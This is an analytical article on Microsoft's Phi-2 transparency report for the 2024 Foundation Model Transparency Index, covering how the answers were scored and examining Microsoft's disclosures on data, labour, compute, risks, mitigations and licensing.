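# Microsoft's Phi-2 Transparency Report for the May 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index

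## How the report was made and scored

In early 2024 Microsoft answered 100 questions about Phi-2, a small language model released in December 2023. The questions came from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project in which researchers at Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Princeton rate AI companies on how much they tell the public about their models. The researchers scored each answer 0 or 1, and Microsoft earned 62 of the 100 points. In May 2024 Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published the answers and scores as a transparency report, Stanford CRFM's *Microsoft* (2024).

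### Phi-2 and the index

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many uses. Phi-2 is a small foundation model that takes in text and produces text. It has 2.7 billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced it at the company's Ignite conference in 2023, and Microsoft Research's release post, *Phi-2*, followed on December 12. Microsoft argued that careful choice of training data could make up for a model's small size. ETCentric's *Microsoft Says Phi-2 Can Outperform Large Language Models* (2023) relayed the company's claim that Phi-2 matched or beat models up to 25 times larger on complex benchmarks.

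Phi-2 has open weights, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters. Microsoft at first allowed this "for research purposes only", under its own licence. By the time of the index it had switched to the MIT licence, a standard licence that places no restrictions on use.

The index was then only a few months old. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) argued that the public was learning less about foundation models even as the models' influence grew, much as had happened with social media. They proposed measuring transparency company by company. Their method comes from the social sciences, which use indexes such as the United Nations' Human Development Index. It combines many small measurements into one number that can be used to rank countries or, here, developers. The measurements are 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, in three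 groups. Upstream indicators concern the resources that went into the model, model indicators concern the model itself, and downstream indicators concern its release and use. Each group is divided into subdomains.

| Group | Indicators | Subdomains, with the number of indicators in each |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 32 | Data (10), data labour (7), compute (7), methods (4), data access (2), data mitigations (2) |
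| Model | 33 | Risks (7), model basics (6), capabilities (5), model mitigations (5), model access (3), limitations (3), trustworthiness (2), inference (2) |
| Downstream | 35 | Distribution (7), impact (7), usage policy (5), model behaviour policy (3), user data protection (3), model updates (3), feedback (3), user interface (2), downstream documentation (2) |

Each indicator is worth one point, so a subject's weight depends on how many indicators the index has on it. The seven on data labour (the work of people who write, label or clean training data) count for as much as the seven on risks.

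The first edition of the index, v1.0, came out in October 2023. The index authors chose ten companies, searched for information each had made public by September 15 of that year, and scored what they found. The average score was 37 out of 100, and Meta had the highest, 54. Microsoft was not one of the ten and appeared only indirectly, because the authors treated its cloud service, Azure, as the main distribution channel for Meta's Llama 2.

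The May 2024 edition (v1.1) used the same 100 indicators as the first. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) changed the indicators substantially and scored 13 companies. Microsoft was in neither the first edition nor the 2025 one, so the Phi-2 report is its only entry in the first three editions.

### From questionnaire to published report

For the May 2024 edition, the index team kept the questions and the standard for a point, but asked companies for the information instead of searching for it. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons for the change. Searching is expensive, can miss information, and can find only what a company has already published. A sentence in a company's documentation may also relate only loosely to an indicator, so the scorer has to guess.

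The format of the answers followed a proposal that largely the same group made in February 2024. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) started from the reports that social media companies publish on takedowns and government requests. They criticized those reports because each platform decides what to include, and so can report unevenly, on matters that suit it. They proposed a fixed list of questions, written by outsiders and identical for every developer. Microsoft therefore had no say over which subjects came up, but it did choose which model to write about and what to write under each subject.

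The work ran from December 2023 to April 2024.

1. In December and January the index authors wrote to the leadership of 19 companies. Fourteen agreed to take part. The five that did not were 01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI.
2. In February each of the 14 named a flagship model, the one model by which the authors would score it, and sent in its answers. The authors' guidance was to weigh "greatest resource expenditure, most advanced capabilities, and greatest societal impact". Microsoft named Phi-2, a choice that the authors had no means of checking against that guidance.
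3. In March two researchers scored every answer independently. With 14 developers and 100 indicators this came to 1,400 decisions. The two agreed on 85.3% of them and settled the other 206 by discussion.
4. In April the authors returned the scores, and the developers contested those they thought wrong, by email and in video meetings. They could clarify an answer or add information that they had never published. Each company then checked its finished report and approved its release.

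The two scorers initially disagreed on 206 scores, or about 15 of each developer's 100 points on average, even though both knew the indicators well and read the same answers. They resolved these differences through discussion, but the final scores still rest on judgement calls. Both scorers belonged to the team that had designed the index, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that future editions might use scorers from outside it.

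The April round matters even more for reading the report, because it made the text a negotiated one. Stanford CRFM (2024) published a version that each developer had "validated and approved for public release", and Bommasani and colleagues state that it differs from what the company first submitted. Under "Release process", for example, the scorers awarded the point and added in brackets that more detail in prose would help with the indicator above, which is advice to Microsoft rather than a reason for a score. The report does not include the March scores, so outsiders cannot tell which of the 62 points Microsoft had from the start and which it gained by arguing or adding information. In the October 2023 edition, where companies could appeal only to material already public, contesting the scores raised them by 1.25 points on average. The 2024 rules left room for larger changes because companies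 could also add information.

### How to read an entry

All 100 entries have the same parts. The table shows two entries from the data subdomain: "Data size", which earned a point, and "Data curation", which did not.

| Part of the entry | Data size | Data curation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the size of the training data public? | Are the curation protocols for all data sources public? |
| Disclosure (Microsoft's answer) | "huggingface, model section" | "to some extent explained" in the papers on two earlier models, Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 |
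| Note (the standard for a point) | A figure in suitable units, to one significant figure, for each type of data | An account of the steps taken to modify the sources, or a statement that there were none |
| References | Phi-2's page on Hugging Face | The two papers |
| Justification (the scorers' reason) | 250 billion tokens | No clear description of the protocol |
| New disclosure? | No | No |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

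Microsoft answered the question on data size by referring to Phi-2's model card, the summary page it published on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. The scorers took the figure of 250 billion tokens from that page. A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model processes as a unit. Microsoft's documentation also gives a figure of 1.4 trillion training tokens. That figure is larger because, as Microsoft Research explains, training made multiple passes over the data, between five and six on average when calculated from the two figures. The scorers' figure is the relevant one because the indicator concerns the size of the dataset.

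The index defines curation as whatever a developer does to its data sources after choosing them, such as annotating or reorganising them. Microsoft cited two technical papers, which it said explain its curation only "to some extent". The scorers called this answer useful but gave it 0. Microsoft also scored 0 under "Data creators", which covers who wrote the text that the model learned from, where it gave no answer.

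A zero can therefore mean that Microsoft gave no answer or that the scorers judged its answer insufficient, and only the entry shows which. Microsoft scored 62 and received 38 zeros, 25 for giving no answer and 13 for insufficient answers.

The words "Not disclosed" can mislead because they fill any empty field, including the references and the justification, and often appear in entries that earned the point. They mean that Microsoft gave no answer only when they appear in the disclosure field. The last field, "New disclosure?", records whether the information was new or had been public before the scoring process began. Eighteen of Microsoft's entries are marked "Yes" there, and all 18 earned a point. Many of them cite the index process itself as the reference, so Microsoft's statement in the report is the only evidence for them.

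### Two rules behind the scores

A large part of Microsoft's score depends on two rules that the index authors set in 2023 and kept in 2024.

Under the explicitness rule, a developer earns a point only for what it states outright or clearly points to. Scorers do not infer missing information, so a blank counts as 0 even where the answer is common knowledge. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that doesn't say who owns its training hardware because the answer seems too obvious, and so gets no point for that indicator. Microsoft wrote "Owner is Microsoft" and got the point. The rule is meant to make scoring reproducible, since anyone with the same text should be able to arrive at the same score.

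Under the other rule, scorers generally award the point if a developer states that it does not do the thing in question, or that the thing does not exist. This is reasonable because the index measures disclosure, and a statement such as "we have no such mechanism" gives the public information. The rule also helped with indicators that several companies had asked to have marked "not applicable", since the only possible scores are 0 and 1.

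Microsoft reported that it has no mechanism for detecting text generated by Phi-2, and it scored 1 for that answer. It scored 0 on whether users harmed by the model have any means of redress, because it left the answer blank. Under the scoring note for redress, a developer also earns the point by reporting that it has no mechanism, so Microsoft could have scored 1 by saying so if it had none.

Bommasani and colleagues did not expect the "none" rule to matter much. In 2023 they described such statements as "exceedingly rare". Scorers then had to find them in existing documentation, and companies seldom publish lists of what they do not do. With a questionnaire, the company is asked all 100 questions directly, and "none" is the easiest answer that can earn a point. The scorers also applied the rule beyond its written terms. The note on who employs the data labourers has no provision for a developer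 without any, but Microsoft earned that point too by replying that no human labour was involved.

The index authors were also generally lenient, beyond what both rules required. They say they usually rounded up when an answer seemed worth half a point, and they acknowledge that some scores may be higher than the documentation warrants. "Data curation" shows that the leniency had limits. Those limits were a matter of judgement, and another pair of scorers could have set them differently.

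### The people involved

Bommasani and colleagues thank Eric Horvitz, Sebastien Bubeck and Suriya Gunasekar of Microsoft for dealing with them, and add that the thanks imply no endorsement of the index. Bubeck and Gunasekar had worked on Phi-2 itself, and its release post lists them as contributors.

The index authors declared their ties to the companies they scored, using a deliberately broad definition of a conflict of interest. One author, the Stanford researcher Percy Liang, was a consultant at Microsoft from May 2018 to May 2023. That work ended about seven months before the authors first wrote to developers for this edition. Their paper does not name the two researchers who scored each answer, so a reader cannot tell whether Liang scored Microsoft's answers.

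## What Microsoft disclosed about data, labour and compute

Microsoft won 20 of the 32 upstream points. It earned every point on data labour and methods, and lost most heavily on data.

| Subdomain | Points | Scored 1 | Scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 4 of 10 | Size, sources, source selection, augmentation | Creators, curation, filtering of harmful content, copyright status, licence status, personal information |
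| Data labour | 7 of 7 | Use of human labour, employer, location, wages, instructions, labour protections, third-party partners | None |
| Data access | 0 of 2 | None | Access by query, direct access |
| Compute | 4 of 7 | Amount of compute, duration, hardware, hardware owner | Energy, carbon emissions, broader environmental impact |
| Methods | 4 of 4 | Stages, objectives, core frameworks, additional dependencies | None |
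| Data mitigations | 1 of 2 | Privacy | Copyright |

Ten of the 20 points came from new disclosures: the answer on selecting data sources, all seven labour answers, the amount of compute, and the statement that Phi-2 had no additional dependencies. Several of these answers are hard to reconcile with the model card and with Microsoft's papers on Phi-1 and Phi-1.5.

### What went into the training data

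The model card lists synthetic text (text one model writes to train another) from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and web text from two public datasets, Falcon RefinedWeb and SlimPajama. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, "assessed" the web text. Microsoft received the point for data sources for this list, since the standard requires named sources and does not accept phrases such as "sourced from the Internet".

For its methods, Microsoft pointed to the two earlier papers. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes Phi-1, a model for writing Python code, built on the idea that a small model learns best from text that resembles a good textbook. The researchers started with more than 35 million samples of public code from The Stack, a large source code collection, and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. They had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 of the samples for "educational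 value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts". They then trained a simple classifier on those ratings and used it to filter the rest, which left about 6 billion of the original 35 billion tokens. Rating everything with GPT-4 would have cost too much. Javaheripi put the price at around $1 million for The Stack's Python code alone in *The Surprising Power of Small Language Models*, a set of Microsoft Research slides. The researchers then used GPT-3.5 to generate just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises.

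Filtering the code improved scores on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. A 350-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered code levelled off at about 12%, while one of the same size trained on the filtered code reached almost 18% in less than half as many training steps.

*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to common sense and general knowledge. The training data for Phi-1.5 combined Phi-1's 7 billion tokens with roughly 20 billion tokens of new synthetic text. Language models tend to repeat themselves when asked for large amounts of similar text, so the researchers seeded the prompts with 20,000 selected topics and included samples of web text. The 6 billion tokens of filtered code were the only training data for Phi-1.5 that did not come from a model.

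Phi-2's dataset has 250 billion tokens, about eight times as many as Phi-1.5's. On the model card, Microsoft does not say how much of the data is synthetic and how much is web text. The list of sources that the scorers quoted is also incomplete. It omits code, but Microsoft states elsewhere on the same card that Phi-2 used Phi-1.5's sources, which include The Stack and Stack Overflow.

Microsoft gave the same answer to three questions: "filtering using GPT4 explained in the Phi1.5 paper and Phi-1". The answer scored 1 for how Microsoft selected sources, 1 for how it augmented its data and 0 for how it filtered out harmful content. It does not mention augmentation, but the scorers followed its reference to the Phi-1.5 paper, found the synthetic data there and gave the point for that.

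### Why six data indicators scored 0

The same papers did not satisfy the scorers on harmful content. According to the reasons Stanford CRFM published, Microsoft had not explained how its GPT-4 filter defined harmful data. The Phi-1 paper supports the scorers, since Gunasekar and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to rate educational value. Such a filter may remove some harmful text, but they did not design it to. Microsoft's descriptions of the Phi-2 filter also differ. On the model card, Microsoft wrote that it selected websites "for safety and educational value", while Microsoft Research listed educational value and content quality as the criteria.

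The scorers found Microsoft's account of data curation unclear, and some of the omissions were deliberate. Gunasekar and colleagues state that they left out some details of how they generated synthetic data "for proprietary reasons". Microsoft left the question about data creators blank.

For copyright and licence status, Microsoft answered that all its web data was on Hugging Face with the relevant files. The scorers replied that they could not find this information there, though the site does have licence information. The *Falcon RefinedWeb* dataset page from TII, the Abu Dhabi institute that built the collection, gives an Open Data Commons Attribution licence. *SlimPajama* (Soboleva, Al-Khateeb and colleagues, 2023) lists licences or terms of use for each part of its dataset, including Wikipedia, GitHub code and a collection of books called Books3. Microsoft linked to neither page and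 did not say which parts of SlimPajama it had used. It would have had a good case for the licence point with links, because the standard requires only some meaningful breakdown of the data. The copyright point would have been harder to win, because a licence for a collection of web pages does not settle who holds the rights to each page, and RefinedWeb alone has 968 million pages.

Microsoft called the question about personal information "not applicable", saying its sources were either synthetic or "public datasets with PII removed". PII is personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers. The scorers gave 0 because the answer did not establish whether the public datasets contained PII. TII supports their doubt in its own description of RefinedWeb, where it warns that the dataset may contain email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and asks users to take care.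 TII describes no step for removing them and suggests only that deleting duplicate text may have made them less common.

In its answers on data mitigations, the steps a developer takes to reduce a problem in its data, Microsoft said it relied on measures already taken in its data sources. On privacy it wrote: "We rely on the PII removal process within the public datasets." On copyright it wrote: "We rely on mitigations within external sources of data used in our model." The privacy answer scored 1 and the copyright answer 0. The scorers' stated reason was that Microsoft had discussed only privacy, but the published copyright answer does not mention privacy. A better reason for the difference is that Microsoft named a specific process for privacy and none for copyright.

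Microsoft received the privacy point for a process that TII does not describe for RefinedWeb. Cerebras' *SlimPajama* describes removing duplicates and very short documents from that dataset's source data, which cut it by about half. Those steps affect personal information only incidentally. The scorers credited Microsoft for describing a mitigation, and nothing in the entry suggests that they checked whether it existed.

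Microsoft later faced two of these questions again. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), and Microsoft posted data summaries for several Phi models in late 2025. Asked in the Phi-2 summary, dated December 4, whether it had used personal data, Microsoft (2025) answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations". It gave much the same answer about copyrighted material. It put the size of the training data at between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens, which is far vaguer than the 250 billion on the model card.

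Microsoft also scored 0 on both data access indicators, which it left blank. Outsiders can download RefinedWeb and SlimPajama, but not Microsoft's filtered selection or the text from GPT-3.5. The scorers would have considered a justification for withholding parts of the data, but Microsoft offered none.

### Three answers compared with Microsoft's papers

Microsoft gave the answer "No human labor is involved" six times and earned six points for it. In the index, data labour also covers collecting and validating data, with no exception for a developer's own staff. But the entry on data source selection quotes the Phi-1.5 paper, in which the researchers say they "carefully selected 20K topics". A model may have helped them with so many, but they made the choice. Gunasekar and colleagues also inspected random samples of code by hand before they designed their filter. Microsoft's answer is therefore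 wrong if read literally, though the amount of work may have been small.

Microsoft's answer is defensible if "human labor" means hired annotators. Gunasekar and colleagues describe GPT-4's ratings as a way to avoid "tedious human-annotation efforts". Microsoft also did not fine-tune Phi-2 on human feedback, a step for which developers often pay large numbers of raters. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) read the answer this way in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* and counted Microsoft among the developers that use no data labour outside their own organisation. But in the same edition, Aleph Alpha reported that its data labourers were all its own employees, working in Germany with the protections of German law. Microsoft could have described its researchers' work in the same way.

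Microsoft answered that "No third parties are involved", although OpenAI's models wrote Phi-2's synthetic text and assessed its web text. The answer is defensible if a third party means a partner that takes part in the project. Microsoft used the models through Azure OpenAI, its own cloud service, and nothing in its papers suggests that OpenAI's staff worked on Phi-2. The scoring standard refers to "partnerships", which supports this reading. But it also reserves the point for a developer that was "the sole entity involved", which is harder to say of Microsoft when another company's model wrote part of the training data.

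The answer "No additional dependencies" has a similar weakness. The standard gives programmable interfaces to outside software as an example of a dependency, and Microsoft used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through such an interface. Microsoft could reply that it used the two models only to prepare data, which the indicator excludes.

The entry on source selection describes Phi-2's data as having "no other material differences" from Phi-1.5's. This wording seems to be Microsoft's, even though it appears in the field for the scorers' reason, because the passage continues in the first person ("our training data"). According to the same passage, the only non-synthetic data used to train Phi-1.5 was filtered code. Two entries earlier, the report lists web text from RefinedWeb and SlimPajama among Phi-2's sources.

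By Microsoft's own account, the web text was a material change. Li and colleagues credited "the absence of web data" for Phi-1.5's lower tendency to produce toxic text. In a November data summary, Microsoft (2025) still described Phi-1.5's data as curated "rather than generic web crawls". The best defence of the phrase is that Li and colleagues also trained a variant, Phi-1.5-web, partly on 88 billion tokens they filtered from RefinedWeb. If "Phi-1.5" includes that variant, web text was not new to Phi-2, but SlimPajama was, because the variant's web text came only from RefinedWeb.

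Microsoft wrote all three answers for a questionnaire that rewarded short, definite statements, which may explain their bluntness better than any intention to mislead.

### Training method

Microsoft answered that Phi-2's training had "only one stage", which is accurate in that Microsoft did not fine-tune the model afterwards. The scorers recorded the training objective as next-word prediction, and the main software as PyTorch, DeepSpeed and FlashAttention.

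However, Microsoft Research described "embedding" the knowledge of a smaller model, Phi-1.5, in Phi-2 in its release post. Javaheripi explains that Microsoft copied the smaller model's trained parameters into the larger one and repeated them to fill the extra space, whereas a new model normally starts with random parameters. In a trial with Phi-1, this raised the HumanEval score from 50.6% to 55.5%. Training Phi-1.5 was therefore, in effect, an earlier stage in making Phi-2, but Microsoft left it out of its answers on methods.

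### The compute figure

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications. Microsoft put the compute for Phi-2 at between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. The standard requires a figure to one significant digit, which a tenfold range does not provide. The scorers acknowledged this but awarded the point because 10²² was "a reasonable upper-bound".

Readers can check that bound against Microsoft's other figures. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. The hardware sets a separate limit. Microsoft used 96 Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs) for 14 days, or 32,256 GPU-hours, and an A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

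| Estimate | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over the dataset | 6 × 2.7 billion parameters × 250 billion tokens | 4.1 × 10²¹ |
| The whole training run | 6 × 2.7 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Most the hardware could do | 32,256 GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 trillion per second | 3.6 × 10²² |

The estimate for the whole run is more than twice the scorers' upper bound. It would require the GPUs to average about 63% of their peak speed, which is high but in line with Microsoft's earlier work. Li and colleagues reported about 1,500 GPU-hours for training Phi-1.5 on 150 billion tokens. At that speed, Phi-2's GPU-hours would amount to about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. The Phi-1 paper's figures, 770 GPU-hours for 51 billion tokens, imply a slower speed and a total of about 1.7 × 10²². The total would be below 10²² only if the GPUs averaged less than 28% of their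 peak, which is too slow to process 1.4 trillion tokens in 14 days.

So 10²² was not a reasonable upper bound, and the true figure was probably about 2 × 10²². The scorers could have seen this from the number of GPUs and the 14 days of training, which they quoted in neighbouring entries.

Microsoft did not show how it reached its range, so the reason for the mismatch is unknown. It may have counted only one pass over the dataset, which gives a result inside the range. Counting all 1.4 trillion tokens, but only the two FLOP per parameter needed to predict each one, gives 7.6 × 10²¹, which is also inside the range.

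Under the standard, developers should also state whether their figure covers more than one training run. Microsoft did not say whether its figure included the training of Phi-1.5, which took about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP by the same rule, or the compute used to generate and rate the data with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Energy and emissions

Microsoft left energy use blank, but its hardware figures allow a rough upper estimate. An A100 of the type common in large clusters draws up to 400 watts, so the GPUs would have used at most about 13 megawatt-hours (MWh) over the 32,256 GPU-hours of the final run. Cooling, the rest of the servers and any earlier experiments would add to that.

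Another developer's disclosure suggests that the total was not far above this. Bommasani and colleagues report that Writer used 812 MWh to train its model on 1,024 A100s for 74 days, or about 450 watts per GPU. Writer's stated total of GPU-hours is half what those figures imply, and using it would double the rate. At these two rates, training Phi-2 would have used roughly 14 to 29 MWh. The standard requires only one significant digit, so Microsoft could probably have earned the point with a short calculation.

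Carbon emissions are harder for an outsider to estimate because they depend on the local electricity supply, and Microsoft named the hardware's owner but not its location. Microsoft also left blank the questions about carbon emissions and broader environmental effects, such as water use for cooling.

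## What Microsoft disclosed about risks, release and usage policy

Microsoft scored 18 of 33 points on the model indicators and 24 of 35 on the downstream indicators. It did best where it could cite the open weights or the MIT licence, and worst on risks, mitigations and the model's effects on the public.

| Group | Subdomain | Points | Scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model basics | 6 of 6 | None |
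| Model | Model access | 3 of 3 | None |
| Model | Capabilities | 5 of 5 | None |
| Model | Limitations | 2 of 3 | Demonstration |
| Model | Risks | 2 of 7 | Description, demonstration, tests of intentional harm, reproducibility of those tests, outside evaluation |
| Model | Model mitigations | 0 of 5 | Description, demonstration, evaluation, reproducibility, outside evaluation |
| Model | Trustworthiness | 0 of 2 | Evaluation, reproducibility |
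| Model | Inference | 0 of 2 | Time, compute |
| Downstream | Distribution | 5 of 7 | Release decisions, products that use the model |
| Downstream | Usage policy | 5 of 5 | None |
| Downstream | Model behaviour policy | 3 of 3 | None |
| Downstream | User interface | 2 of 2 | None |
| Downstream | User data protection | 3 of 3 | None |
| Downstream | Model updates | 3 of 3 | None |
| Downstream | Feedback | 2 of 3 | Government inquiries |
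| Downstream | Impact | 0 of 7 | Monitoring, applications, market sectors, people affected, usage reports, geography, redress |
| Downstream | Downstream documentation | 1 of 2 | Responsible use |

Microsoft earned all 18 of its model points with information that was already public. Eight of its downstream points came from new disclosures. In each, Microsoft reported that something did not exist or did not apply, such as restrictions on use or a tool for detecting Phi-2's text.

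### Capabilities and access

Anyone can download Phi-2's open weights and inspect the model's size and architecture, which settled most of the questions on model basics and access. For capabilities, Microsoft cited its December 2023 release post, where Microsoft Research wrote that Phi-2 did better than Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on "coding and math". In the post's table, Phi-2 scored higher than Llama 2 on coding (53.7 to 38.3) but lower on mathematics (61.1 to 64.1), so the claim holds only if the two subjects are combined.

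The scorers accepted these results as reproducible because they presume that standard tests are. Microsoft had told them that it ran the tests with a public software package and "slight custom modifications", which it did not describe. Such details can affect scores considerably. The *Phi-3 Technical Report*, which Microsoft published in April 2024 on the next model in the series, gave Phi-2 a score of 47.0 on the coding test HumanEval, and a later version of the report gave it 59.0.

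### Limitations and risks

To describe Phi-2's risks, Microsoft cited its model card, which lists seven limitations: inaccurate code and facts, weak coverage of programming languages other than Python, unreliable responses to instructions, difficulty with anything but standard English, societal biases, toxicity, and verbosity. The scorers gave Microsoft the point for limitations but not the one for risks because, according to Stanford CRFM's published explanation, the card "discloses only limitations, not risks".

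That reason is weak. The index defines a limitation as something a model cannot do, and a risk as a possible bad consequence of its use. Its examples of risks include bias and hallucination (plausible but false statements). By those definitions, at least three of the seven items (inaccurate facts, bias and toxicity) are risks, regardless of the heading Microsoft used.

The standard also requires a description of risks from malicious use, such as fraud or disinformation, and here the zero is easier to defend. The closest the card comes is a warning that Phi-2 "can still produce harmful content if explicitly prompted or instructed to do so". Microsoft did not describe what someone might do with that content. It also left blank the questions on demonstrating limitations and risks, testing for intentional harm, and outside evaluation of risks.

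### The evidence from ToxiGen and TruthfulQA

Microsoft scored two points on risks, both for tests of unintentional harm. One was for running such tests, and the other was because outsiders could repeat them. Microsoft cited the model card and the Phi-3 report. The scorers based the first point on results from the ToxiGen and TruthfulQA benchmarks.

ToxiGen is a collection of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half toxic and half benign. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) generated the statements with OpenAI's GPT-3 to train better hate speech detectors. About 98% of the statements contain no slurs or swearing, so a detector cannot rely on keywords.

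Microsoft uses part of the collection to test language models. According to Li and colleagues, the testers measure the probability the model assigns to each of 6,541 sentences from the collection. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the model is less likely to produce the toxic sentences relative to the benign ones.

Microsoft Research published Phi-2's results as a bar chart in the release post. For all 13 groups, Phi-1.5 scored highest, Phi-2 came second and Meta's Llama-7B came last. Phi-2 was trained on web text, so its lower scores than Phi-1.5's fit Microsoft's earlier view that leaving out web text had made Phi-1.5 less toxic.

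The chart does not support Microsoft Research's claim that Phi-2 behaved better than "existing open-source models that went through alignment", meaning further training to make a model safer or more helpful. The only outside model in the chart, Llama-7B, is a base model that had no such training.

The ToxiGen test is also indirect, because the model doesn't write anything. For Phi-1.5, Li and colleagues added a more direct test, writing 86 prompts to probe for toxic output and grading the responses by hand. Phi-1.5 failed on 34 of them, compared with 54 for Llama2-7B and 50 for Falcon-7B. A model can therefore score well on ToxiGen and still fail often when prompted. Microsoft reported no such test of Phi-2 in the release post.

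*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror, and a model that has learned to imitate human writing may reply that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model tested in the paper answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. In a multiple-choice version, the score is the share of probability that the model assigns to the true answers.

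A TruthfulQA result for Phi-2 is hard to find in anything Microsoft cited. Neither the release post nor a July 2026 copy of the model card has one, though Microsoft may have edited the card since the scoring. The results table in the later version of the Phi-3 report has a row for TruthfulQA, but Phi-2's cell is blank. *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025), which takes its figures for the Phi models from Microsoft's reports, has a dash for Phi-2's TruthfulQA result.

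Researchers outside Microsoft did run the test. *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (Bellagente, Tow and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 44.5 for Phi-2 and scores between 33.1 and 45.8 for the ten other small models it compared, which puts Phi-2 near the top of a weak group. The index scorers may have seen an earlier model card that included a result, or they may have mistaken Phi-3's score for Phi-2's.

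Microsoft's two points can be defended without TruthfulQA. The standard requires clear evaluations of more than one risk, reported no later than the model's release. The ToxiGen chart was released with the model and is relevant to both toxicity and bias.

The April Phi-3 report contains other results on harm for Phi-2, which Microsoft included as a comparison for the new model. Microsoft had GPT-4 simulate conversations with each model and then evaluated the responses. In the table below, ungroundedness is how far a response departs from the information in the prompt, on a scale from 0 to 4. The percentages are the shares of responses at or above a set level of harm. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to ignore its safeguards.

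| Test (lower is better) | Phi-2 | Phi-3-mini | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungroundedness | 1.481 | 0.603 | 0.935 | 0.679 | 0.328 |
| Intellectual property | 24.00% | 23.95% | 56.20% | 38.33% | 37.30% |
| Continuing harmful text | 2.93% | 0.75% | 2.58% | 1.28% | 1.30% |
| Summarising harmful text | 14.35% | 10.00% | 22.33% | 10.33% | 8.20% |
| Jailbreaks | 15.00% | 12.29% | 15.57% | 11.43% | 13.00% |

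Phi-2 was the worst of the five models on ungroundedness and on continuing harmful text, and second worst on summarising harmful text and on jailbreaks. It did well only on intellectual property. These figures are more informative about Phi-2's risks than the ToxiGen chart, but they could hardly have earned either point, because Microsoft published them four months after releasing the model and the tests are internal to the company.

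Microsoft left the question about outside evaluation of risks blank, though it might have earned a third point there. It had already cited Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, as outside evidence of Phi-2's capabilities. One of the leaderboard's six tests is TruthfulQA, which the scorers had accepted as a test of harm.

### Mitigations

Microsoft answered four of the five questions on mitigating the model's risks and scored 0 on all of them.

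Microsoft described filtered and synthetic data as a first layer of mitigation. It added that the model card and the Phi-3 report mention "safety training and instruction tuning". The scorers checked the card and found that it contradicted this, quoting its statement that Phi-2 "has not undergone instruction fine-tuning". Instruction fine-tuning is further training on examples of requests and good responses, and developers often use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

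The Phi-3 report describes safety training only for Phi-3. Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-3-mini on safety examples and then trained it to avoid responses that the company had marked as unwanted. An internal red team, which tries to provoke a model into misbehaving, looked for remaining weaknesses. Phi-2 had no such further training, and Microsoft said in its answer on methods that there was "only one stage".

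The standard requires more than one mitigation, and the scorers counted only one, Microsoft's choice of data. This was a strict reading, since filtering web text and generating synthetic text are arguably two mitigations.

Microsoft cited only the Phi-3 report for the demonstration and evaluation of its mitigations. That report charts harmful responses before and after safety training, but for Phi-3-mini rather than Phi-2. Microsoft submitted its first answers in February 2024, two months before the Phi-3 report came out, so it probably added these citations while contesting its scores.

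Microsoft had a better argument on whether outsiders can evaluate its mitigations, replying that if a mitigation is part of the open model, "anyone can test it". The scorers rightly objected that an outsider would need some way to measure the effect of the data. Testing Phi-2 shows how toxic it is, but not how toxic it would have been with different data. To learn that, a researcher needs a second model trained without the filtering or the synthetic text. Li and colleagues trained variants of this kind for Phi-1.5, including one on filtered web data alone, but Microsoft described none for Phi-2.

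Microsoft's model card gave a reason for releasing Phi-2 without safety training. The company wanted to offer researchers "a non-restricted small model to explore vital safety challenges", including ways to reduce toxicity directly after the initial training. This is a coherent reason to release a raw model, and it would have been a more accurate answer than the Phi-3 citations. The standard also awards the description point to a developer that reports no mitigation.

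Microsoft left blank the two trustworthiness questions, which cover matters such as a model's robustness and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. It also left blank the two questions on inference (running a trained model), although Li and colleagues had reported that Phi-1.5 takes under 3 milliseconds per token on one A100. Phi-2's inference compute is also easy to estimate. At two FLOP per parameter for each token, generating 100,000 tokens takes roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

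### The licence and the usage policy

The file history on Hugging Face dates Phi-2's first licence file (Microsoft, 2023) to December 13, 2023, and its replacement to January 5, 2024. Willison (2024), in *6th January 2024*, described the change as a move from a non-commercial research licence to the MIT licence. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's mini LLM Phi-2 is now open source*, the MIT licence requires only that users keep the copyright and licence notices.

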